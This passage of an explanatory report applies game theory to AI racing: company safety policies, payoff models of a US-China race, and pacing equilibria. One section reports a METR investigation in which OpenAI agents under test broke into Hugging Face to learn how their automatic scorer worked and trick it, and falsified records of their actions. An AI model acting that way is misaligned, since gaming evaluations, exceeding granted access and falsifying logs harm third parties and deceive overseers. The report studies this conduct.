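Taken at face value, the clause means that OpenAI keeps its full safeguards as long as its rivals keep theirs, which suggests that R is above T. It may loosen them if a rival doesn't, which suggests that P is above S. OpenAI also says it set the conditions partly to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", so R is presumably above P, which would make these stag hunt preferences. But the clause only permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards. If it would never do so, S is above P and its preferences are those of harmony. The pause-or-race table is also too coarse here, because it has no option for a company that loosens its safeguards but keeps them stricter than a rival's.

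Under Anthropic's earlier, simpler policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This did not depend on what rivals did. Read literally, the policy ranks R above T and S above P, which is the ordering in a harmony game.

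In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it loses that lead or can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it needs to in order to match its competitors, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument. Otherwise it makes no such commitment, because if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

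At face value, these are also stag hunt preferences, to hold back if the others do and otherwise keep going. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* qualifies the second part by adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the commitments do not cover. That leaves the order of P and S open, so harmony is possible again.

Anthropic could have changed its policy in February without any change in its preferences. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The remark concerns *q*, the company's confidence in its rivals. With the stag hunt payoffs above, a company switches from pausing to racing when that confidence falls from 60% to 40%, even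 if its payoffs stay the same. The company's official explanation, Anthropic (2026), adds that some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to build alone. This concerns the company's options, since a promise to pause until those safeguards exist could become a promise to pause indefinitely.

The old pledge was also less absolute than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. An analyst who had read that warning would have classed Anthropic as a stag hunt player from the start. Many people thought the pledge was firmer, partly because of what they heard in person. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times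 that the policy was binding.

### Why a policy may be strategic

A company publishes its policy knowing that rivals, regulators, customers and its own staff will read it. Anthropic says openly that it hoped its first policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones and would push Anthropic's own staff to build safeguards faster.

Players with very different payoffs have reason to publish the same clause, so it is hard for an analyst to infer payoffs from it. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player that races gets 5 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival races too, so it gains by persuading the rival that it would reciprocate a pause. A deadlock player can also offer to pause if everyone else does, as long as it expects the condition never to hold. (Anthropic's condition, strong evidence about every relevant competitor, is hard to meet, though there are good reasons for it to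 be strict.) In chicken, a player wants its rival to believe that it will race if the rival does, even if it would actually give way. Because such statements can be strategic, OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses are consistent with all of these games.

A statement is better evidence of what a player wants if a player with other payoffs would have lost a lot by making it. OpenAI gives up nothing under its clause until a rival releases a dangerous system. But Anthropic could expect people to hold it against the company when it dropped its pause pledge, and the post from inside Anthropic predicted that some would be upset. A company that planned to pause alone would have had little reason to provoke that reaction. Dropping the pledge is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic preferred P to S in the circumstances it expected. Its promise to match careful rivals is weaker evidence that it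 prefers R to T.

### Working backwards from conduct

Economists call a preference *revealed* if they infer it from a choice. The idea goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson about consumers. Someone who buys tea when coffee is available at the same price presumably prefers tea. The inference is harder in a game because a player's choice depends on what it expects others to do as well as on what it wants. A developer that races has shown only that, at the time, it expected to do at least as well by racing as by holding back, meaning that *q*T + (1 − *q*)P was at least as high as *q*R + (1 − *q*)S. It may have raced because it strongly wanted to win or because it expected its rivals to race.

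*Inverse game theory* deals with this by assuming that the players were in equilibrium, so that each correctly anticipated the others. Ordinary game theory starts from payoffs and looks for equilibria. The inverse problem starts from the observed choices, *a*\*, and looks for payoffs *u* that would make those choices an equilibrium:

*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*\*, *a*₋*ᵢ*\*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a*₋*ᵢ*\*) + δ for every player *i* and every other option *aᵢ*.

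Here *a*₋*ᵢ*\* stands for what everyone except *i* did, and δ is a small margin. In words, no player could have done as well by changing its own choice alone. Without the margin, a table full of zeros would satisfy the condition, because a player who cares about nothing never gains by switching. Even with it, infinitely many tables qualify. A common way to choose among them is to start from estimates *û*, perhaps from experts, and find the qualifying payoffs that are closest to them:

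minimise Σ(*u* − *û*)² subject to the condition above.

Suppose experts estimate that two developers have harmony payoffs (T = 2, R = 3, P = 0, S = 1), but both developers are racing. For neither to gain by pausing alone, P must be above S. If we require a margin of 0.2, the smallest correction raises P to 0.6 and lowers S to 0.4, which turns harmony into a stag hunt and leaves T and R unchanged. Seeing both developers race gives no information about T or R, so the conclusion that they would pause together if they trusted each other rests entirely on the experts' estimates.

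*Structural estimation* uses many decisions instead of one and allows for some randomness in each. The analyst writes down a formula for the probability of every choice, given the payoffs, and finds the payoffs that make the actual record most likely:

maximise Σ log Pr(observed choice | payoffs, circumstances).

A common formula sets the probability of racing at 1/(1 + e^(−*D*)), where *D* is how much better racing is than pausing. Suppose a developer made 40 comparable decisions, each time knowing what its rival was doing. It raced in 18 of the 20 cases where the rival raced and in 6 of the 20 where the rival paused. The best estimate of P − S is then ln(18/2), about 2.2, and the best estimate of T − R is ln(6/14), about −0.85. This developer prefers to match its rival. If it were unsure about the rival, it should pause when *q*, the probability that the rival pauses, is above 2.2/(2.2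 + 0.85), or about 72%.

The method works best with many similar cases. In the early 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied isolated American towns to find how large a town had to be to support a second doctor, dentist or plumber. This let them infer, without seeing anyone's accounts, how much a competitor reduces profits. However, there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so analysts have few comparable release decisions to study. Those decisions also influence one another, and the technology changes between them.

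### Three games that look the same

The most common observation in AI is that everyone is racing. The table below shows three sets of payoffs that would produce it.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Payoff if both race | Payoff for switching alone to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 5, 1, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |

In all three games, a player loses by switching while the other keeps racing, so mutual racing is an equilibrium of each. An analyst who observes mutual racing therefore cannot tell which game the players are in. This is an *identification problem*, meaning that even perfect data of this kind would fit several explanations. More months of mutual racing would not help, because each month repeats the same comparison of P with S.

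Four payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. Seeing both players race rules out only the 12 rankings in which a player prefers pausing alone (S) to both racing (P), and only if each player knew the other would race. Suppose, for example, that the game is chicken, and a player gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both pause, 1 for pausing alone and 0 if both race. A player should then race if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to pause. If both players think so, both will race, and both will regret it because each would have done better by pausing.

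Different observations can separate the three games:

| What the analyst observes | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival visibly stops | Keeps racing | Pauses | Keeps racing |
| Someone offers a joint pause with heavy penalties for cheating | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Someone offers a joint pause with inspections but no penalties | Accepts, then races | Accepts and pauses | Refuses, or accepts and races |

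A rival's pause is especially useful evidence when its cause is unrelated to the player's actions, such as a court order, a shortage of chips or a technical failure. If the player keeps racing during the pause, it ranks T above R, which narrows the 12 remaining rankings to six. If it then accepts a joint pause with penalties that would bind it too, it ranks R above P. Only T > R > P > S satisfies all three comparisons, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

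The offer is necessary because no player can choose alone between mutual pausing and mutual racing. Even the imaginary record of 40 decisions would not show whether that developer puts R above P. Negotiations give some evidence, but a refusal is hard to interpret. A government may turn down a treaty because it prefers the race, or because it does not believe the inspections would work. An analyst can test this by checking how the government responds when the other side offers better inspections. A player that wants a joint pause should become more willing, while a deadlock player will find a new objection.

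A pause can also mislead. Fear of retaliation in later rounds may lead a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs to stop when its rival stops, which makes it look like a stag hunt player.

### What OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve

An analyst studying an AI system may have a record of the reasoning it wrote before it acted, which is rarely available for a company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a colleague from Redwood Research study the agents' conduct on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged.

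The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. METR reached this conclusion a month after OpenAI's July account, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described as saying that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were trying to learn about the scorer. Many were also already confident that their tasks were impossible by the permitted route, as they in fact were, so legitimate solutions would have been of little use to them. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, confirms that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining the attack. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

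Within hours, the agents had an improper way to produce answers that would have earned a passing score, but they held back. Their reasoning records showed that they believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. An analyst who saw only the agents' conduct and assumed that they understood the scoring would have wrongly concluded that they wanted something other than a high score.

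It is less clear how much the agents cared about one another's results. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group, which suggests they wanted the group to succeed, but some of these agents thought they had already forfeited their own score and so had little to lose. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate, and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for some hours before the attack joined in when asked, but wanting the group to succeed, being trained to collaborate and taking messages as instructions would all predict this.

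The reasoning records are probably more candid than a company's published policy. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. METR is unsure why they assumed this. But written reasoning can leave out some of what leads a model to act.

The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident that it could tell. Some transcripts had gaps, and about 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the falsified entries METR found were small and obvious tests.

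Investigators could distinguish between the explanations by giving the same model tasks that it can solve, removing the scorer, or cutting off the messages from other agents, and seeing whether its conduct changes. But OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, and METR could not query it. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful under other conditions. The evidence about what the agents were trying to do that week is good, but we can only guess from it what they would do in a different game.

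## Working out which game the payoffs make

Few people can say what racing while its rival holds back is worth to a government, but they are more likely to have a view on how probable an AI disaster is, how bad it would be and how much the winner of a race would gain. A model can turn these views into the payoffs T, R, P and S, which identify the game. Three recent models do this for two countries racing to build AGI or *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Analysts who agree about the danger can still arrive at different games if they use models with different assumptions.

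### RAND's threshold

The simplest of the three models comes from *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. In this report's terms, the baseline pace is pausing and the accelerated pace is racing, although a country that pauses in this model keeps working towards AGI. Exactly one country always reaches it.

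The first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one pauses, its chance falls to *x*, which is below one-half. If either country races, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war. The expected payoffs are:

- T = (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*
- R = (A + B)/2
- P = (A + B)/2 − *c*
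- S = *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c*

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*. The first term, *k*, is what a country gains by improving its chance of being first. Racing is dominant when *k* is larger than *c*.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3. Then *k* = 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the game depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 16.

| Shared cost *c* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
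| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Stag hunt |

Abraham and colleagues call the second game a coordination game.

P − S is 16 in both rows. A country whose rival is racing suffers *c* whether or not it races, so it gains 16 by racing too, even if *c* stands for human extinction. This follows from the model's assumption that one racer is enough to bring on all of *c*, and it rules out harmony and chicken. Deadlock is also impossible, since R is always above P by *c*.

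The model also shows how confident a country must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. A country gains *k* by racing whatever its rival does, but pausing avoids *c* only if the rival also pauses. If the chance of that is *q*, the country should pause when *q* × *c* is larger than *k*. At *c* = 25 it has to be more than 64% confident that the rival will pause, and at *c* = 17 more than 94%. When *c* is only slightly larger than *k*, the game is a stag hunt, but a small doubt about the rival is enough to make racing the better choice.

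### The crossover probability of doom

A shared cost of 25 is hard to match to anything a leader has said. Leaders more often talk about the probability of catastrophe, and a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, starts from there. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *m*, both sides get D, a large negative number. If neither side builds the AI, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that races alone always gets there first, and two racers have equal chances. So:

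- T = (1 − *m*)W + *m*D
- R = 0
- P = *m*D
- S = −(1 − *m*)W + *m*D

W drops out of P because each side is as likely to win as to lose. The game changes where T equals R, so (1 − *m*)W + *m*D = 0. Moving the terms with *m* to one side gives W = *m*(W − D), and the crossover is

*m* = W/(W − D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, D is −9W and the crossover is W/(10W), or 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover and a stag hunt above it. If doom is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1%.

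The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence could not stop an AGI race unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". On this model, 50% is the right crossover only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The post's author thinks it is conservative to treat doom as nine times as bad as winning is good, and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the probability of doom at 10% or more.

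At a probability of doom of exactly 10%, a player with this ratio is indifferent between pausing and racing even if it is certain that its rival will pause. The rule for trust has the same form as RAND's, with (1 − *m*)W in place of *k* and *m* times the size of D in place of *c*. At a 12% probability of doom, a player should pause only if it is more than 81% confident that its rival will pause, and at 20% only if it is more than 44% confident.

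The crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses to a rival that has stopped. But the trust required rises from 44% to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only one-fifth as bad as winning is good, the game is deadlock when the probability of doom is below about 4%, because two racers then expect to do better than two pausers.

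People can also disagree about the value of winning, W. One commenter on the post noted that someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may see its early arrival as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. For that person, W is enormous and the crossover moves up. The author replied that company chief executives might well think this way but that most government decision-makers do not.

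Development costs, by contrast, lower the crossover. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first player to deploy AGI gets the prize if the system is aligned, bears the loss from a catastrophe if it isn't, and pays an investment cost in both cases. With no investment cost and a payoff of zero for the loser, the crossover is the same 10% if the catastrophic loss is nine times the prize. An investment cost of half the prize lowers it to 5%.

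### A leader and a laggard

In both of these models the countries are equally capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one of them start ahead. Their model has four variables:

- **The capability gap** between the leader and the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage**, from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, in multiples of the value of winning safely.
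- **Uncertainty**, σ. The higher it is, the less the gap decides who wins.

A country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. Racing against a pausing rival shifts the capability gap by 0.15 in the racing country's favor. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)).

Let *L* be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the winner takes all and σ is 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that a country should pause alongside a pausing rival when C is above about 5.2*L* − 1, and even against a racing rival when C is above about 19.7*L* − 1. The table applies these formulas with C = 2, which means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

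| Gap | Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Leader | Laggard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Does what its rival does | Does what its rival does | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | Does what its rival does | Races | Both race |
| 0.2 | 88% | Pauses | Races | Only the leader pauses |

Roussel and colleagues call these regions Trust, Preemption and Subversion. In their fourth region, Safe Harmony, both countries pause. With a gap of 0.2, that happens once C is above about 3.6.

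In Subversion, the unfamiliar case, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also lowers the overall chance of disaster from 15% to less than 6%, because a careful country will now probably win. On balance, the leader is slightly better off. The laggard accepts the danger because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. An observer who saw only the leader's pause might mistake it for misplaced trust, but the leader would pause even if it expected the laggard to race.

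Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption dominates when the countries are nearly level, but an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, since both powers would then get the technology at about the same time and keep the present balance. The formulas partly support each view. When the countries are exactly level, mutual pausing can hold once C is above 1.6. A gap of 0.1 raises that threshold to 2.8, because the laggard has more to gain from a sprint. A small lead is therefore more dangerous than none, but with a larger lead the leader starts to pause on its own.

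Higher uncertainty favours pausing. If σ doubles to 0.2, two evenly matched countries each pause whatever the other does once C is above 2.2, down from 8.9. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In the formulas, though, one of the countries always wins, so σ measures how much luck there is in the race. The value 0.15 sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a country gains from it. If a country could gain the same speed at a 5% risk, all the thresholds would change.

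### Why the models disagree

In each of these models, a country weighs a better chance of winning against the extra harm it would suffer from its own racing. That extra harm can depend on whether the rival pauses or races. Suppose, as in the RAND example, that a better chance of winning is worth 16 in either case.

| | Racing against a racing rival adds harm below 16 | Racing against a racing rival adds harm above 16 |
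|---|---|---|
| **Racing against a pausing rival adds harm below 16** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Racing against a pausing rival adds harm above 16** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

Abraham and colleagues' model can produce only the left-hand column, because a second racer adds nothing to the shared cost. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If each racer added 25 to the shared cost, for example, the stag hunt would become harmony. The LessWrong post has the same restriction because it assumes that only the winner's AI matters and that every racer is equally likely to lose control. Its author accepts that harmony becomes possible if a loser's AI could also cause doom. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses against a racing rival might still win and prevent the disaster, which is why a leader may pause alone.

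All three models assume that a disaster hits both countries. If it hit only the country that caused it, a country could protect itself by holding back even if its rival raced. Added harm of 25 would then produce harmony and added harm of 10 a prisoner's dilemma, and no level in between would produce a stag hunt. The stag hunt depends on a harm that a single racer can cause and everyone suffers.

A pause also means different things in these models. In those by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, someone still builds the technology, but more carefully, while in the LessWrong post nobody builds it. Someone who expects great benefits from safe AGI should value mutual pausing much more in the first case than in the second, so an analyst should ask when the pause would end before judging how good it would be.

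The payoffs also depend on how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. AI may improve in many small steps, in which case a system would have to be far more than one step ahead of its rivals to dominate them. A long lead is also hard to keep, because rivals can steal the model, train their own on its outputs or sabotage the data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by the same two authors and Matthew Rendall, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence.

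AI can speed up AI research, which could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that progress this fast would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, and a country that has lost control has no advantage. They present this as a reason for doubt, not a settled conclusion. Even partial doubt can change which game the payoffs make. If the second country's payoff in the RAND example is 60 instead of 20, *k* falls from 16 to 8, and a shared cost of 10 is enough for a stag hunt.

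### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

People who think the race cannot stop usually stress how terrible it would be to lose. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate. This makes S, the payoff for holding back while the other country races, very low, which is consistent with a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if a country would also race when it was sure the other had stopped.

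A government could reasonably think that its own developers are careful and its rival's are not. Racing alone would then look fairly safe to it, and pausing alone would look doubly dangerous. If both governments think this, both have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, however seriously they take the risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out several other reasons before arguing against them. Controlled AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, and delay postpones those benefits. Safety research may also depend on having advanced systems to study and to use as research assistants, in which case a pause would improve safety less than it seems to. And if a short lead can quickly become decisive, the best time to speed up is when a rival has stopped.

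Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds that any treaty would be unstable because one side could too easily sprint ahead in a sudden "breakout". Part of this argument concerns T, since he thinks a successful breakout would bring an overwhelming reward. The rest concerns trust and also applies in a stag hunt. In the RAND example with *c* = 25, a government that is only 50% confident in its rival should race.

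The prisoner's dilemma fits some military technology well. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival over drones that kill without human confirmation. Mutual limits (R) would be a solid result for the minister's country, but it does best by accelerating while the rival holds back (T), because that brings a decisive advantage in the air. Such drones could cause accidents and escalation, but most of the danger from one side's drones falls on the other side, so the shared harm is too small to bring T below R.

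### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence, using the same premises as those who favor a race. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. It then describes three barriers to victory.

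The first barrier is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. A state could avoid this only if it kept a vast project secret, or if its rivals did not understand the stakes or thought they could win the race themselves. The second barrier is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it, and the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when control is hardest. The third barrier is the concentration of power at home, because whoever controlled the system would have more power than democratic checks could contain.

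Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, which is another name for a stag hunt.

The first two barriers lower T for any government that wants to survive. The third is weaker as a claim about incentives. The end of liberal democracy would be a loss to the country, but the people deciding could be the few who would gain unchecked power, and they might not see it as a loss. An authoritarian government also has less democracy to lose.

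Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a stag hunt from nearly the opposite premise. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0, and adjust it as their argument proceeds:

| Step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than it looks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
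| Being first may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T and R tie |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter. The longest part of the paper's argument, about the dangers of racing, lowers P without changing that order, so the game stays the same. The paper could have lowered T as well, since a state racing alone can also lose control of its AI. It suggests in a footnote that the dangers might be worse than domination by a rival. That would put P below S, and a state should then pause even if its rival races.

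Together, the two papers weaken the case for treating the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma. A government that races alone risks a war and a system it cannot control if superintelligence is decisive, and wins less if it isn't. The race can still be a prisoner's dilemma for a government that expects a large prize, a manageable risk and no attack.

Others have since taken the cooperative side, including Martin and Kelly (2026), who argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a stag hunt, though, restraint is rational for each country only if it trusts the other enough. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also describe global AI competition as a stag hunt, but the shared benefits they have in mind are preventing dangerous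 misunderstandings and gaining from commerce. Two countries could be in a stag hunt over crisis hotlines and trade and in a prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence, so writers who agree on the label may still disagree about which options the countries are choosing between.

### When the rival's payoffs are uncertain

All three models assume that both countries see the same costs. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This suggests that the perceived cost is rising, but nobody can tell from such evidence whether C is 1 or 4.

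The statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced *adversarial risk analysis* in 2009 for this situation. The analyst assigns probabilities to the rival's possible payoffs, works out what the rival would do in each case, and uses that forecast to choose the best option for one side. The analyst does not have to assume that the rival plays an equilibrium strategy or shares the analyst's view of the world.

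In the RAND example, the threshold is 16. If an analyst thinks the rival's perceived *c* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, the probability that it is below 16 is 16/40. The rival then has a 40% chance of having prisoner's dilemma incentives and a 60% chance of having stag hunt incentives.

The rival is not 60% likely to pause, though, because that also depends on its confidence in the other side.

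| Rival's confidence that the other side will pause | It pauses if its *c* is above | Chance that it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 50% |
| 50% | 32 | 20% |
| 40% or less | 40 or more | 0% |

A country whose own *c* is 25 needs to be 64% confident before it pauses, so it should race in every row. One whose *c* is 30 needs to be 53% confident and should pause only if the rival is nearly certain of it.

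The results are worse if both countries are in the analyst's position and both know it. Suppose each starts out thinking the other is 60% likely to pause. Each will then pause only if its own *c* is above 26.7, which has a probability of 33%. But if the other side is only 33% likely to pause, a country needs a *c* of 48 to justify pausing, and the maximum is 40. Neither pauses, even though each probably has stag hunt incentives and there is a 36% chance that both do. If *c* could be as high as 80 instead, each country could correctly believe that the other was about 72% likely to pause, because with that belief each would pause if its own *c* was above 22, which has a probability of 72%.

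The reliability of these probabilities depends on the range from 0 to 40, which needs justification. An analyst who can't decide between 40 and 80 should report both results, since one predicts a race and the other allows a pause. The calculation also assumes that the rival correctly understands its own situation and knows roughly what the other side thinks of it. A rival with mistaken beliefs may not behave as any row of the table predicts.

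### The named games among the 78

In 1966 the game theorists Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified all the two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables. Many of these are the same game with the rows, columns or players swapped, and removing the duplicates leaves 78 games.

Only 12 of the 78 games are symmetric, meaning that the two players are in the same position. Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken, deadlock and harmony are five of these 12. The other 66 are asymmetric, and Roussel and colleagues' Subversion is an example. With a gap of 0.2 and C = 2, the leader ranks the outcomes as a harmony player would, and the laggard ranks them as a prisoner's dilemma player would. This mixed game has no familiar name. Only the leader pauses in it, which an analyst would not expect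 after labelling it either harmony or a prisoner's dilemma.

The classification also separates 21 games in which the players agree on the best outcome, including stag hunt and harmony, from 57 in which they do not, including prisoner's dilemma, chicken and deadlock. Rapoport and Guyer called the first group "no-conflict" games. That label can mislead, because players in a stag hunt can still end up racing.

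*GT-HarmBench* links games to typical problems in AI safety: the prisoner's dilemma to capability races, chicken to brinkmanship and the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices. It uses two other games for setting standards. In a pure coordination game, the players only need to choose the same standard. In *battle of the sexes*, they also want to match, but each prefers a different standard. For example, two labs may both want common safety tests and disagree only about whose tests to use. An analyst who begins with the pause-or-race table will miss both of these games, because neither is a contest between pausing and racing.

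It is safest to write down each player's ranking first and look for a name afterwards.

### What two-by-two tables leave out

A table with two options cannot represent a country that slows down without stopping, or one that races now and pauses later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both patterns using two firms. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of one, while safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between zero and one. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Besides racing, the firms can *pace*, which means keeping the more advanced firm's capability in line with safety.

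Suppose two firms have equal capabilities and safety research has kept up with them. They do better by both keeping pace with safety research than by both racing forever if racing exposes them to an average disaster rate above (1 − *g*) × *G*, where *G* is how fast their profits grow when both go at full speed and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. The rate is an average because the danger grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety. If *G* is 10% a year and safety research moves at 60% of full speed, pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by 4 percentage points a year, so it is the better joint choice if racing carries an average disaster risk of more than about 4% a year.

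That compares only P with R. To predict what the firms will do, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends on the current positions of both firms and of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. In a middle range both are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt, and when the danger is high only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the racing equilibrium remains even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. The firms in this model care only about profit, so concern for the public would make pacing easier still.

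In the pacing equilibrium, the leader sometimes pauses while the follower races to catch up. This is part of the cooperation, although on a two-by-two table it looks like one side exploiting the other. It adds no danger while the follower is behind, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. An analyst who sees a follower speed up after the leader pauses should therefore check what the follower does after catching up before calling it a cheat.

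A payoff table also covers a period of time, and the choice of period can change the game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This is deadlock, in which two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over the whole race, however, unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 if nothing goes wrong. If the accumulated risk exceeds about 13%, the safe pair does better, even though being unsafe still has the higher payoff in every round. A company that assesses one release at a time could correctly diagnose deadlock each time and still be in a social dilemma over the year.

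Using a payoff table also means assuming that each side can eventually see the other's choice. Fudenberg and Koh study the case where a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the harder pacing is to sustain, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

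## Mapping who knows what

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model even though the firms' payoffs stay the same. So an analyst has to record what each player knows when it chooses, as well as what it wants.

### Three lists for each decision

For every decision in the game, the analyst writes down:

1. what the chooser has observed by then, such as test results or a rival's announcement
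2. which of those observations the other players know about
3. what stays private, because the chooser is hiding it from others or they are hiding it from the chooser.

Things that only the analyst knows don't belong on any of the lists.

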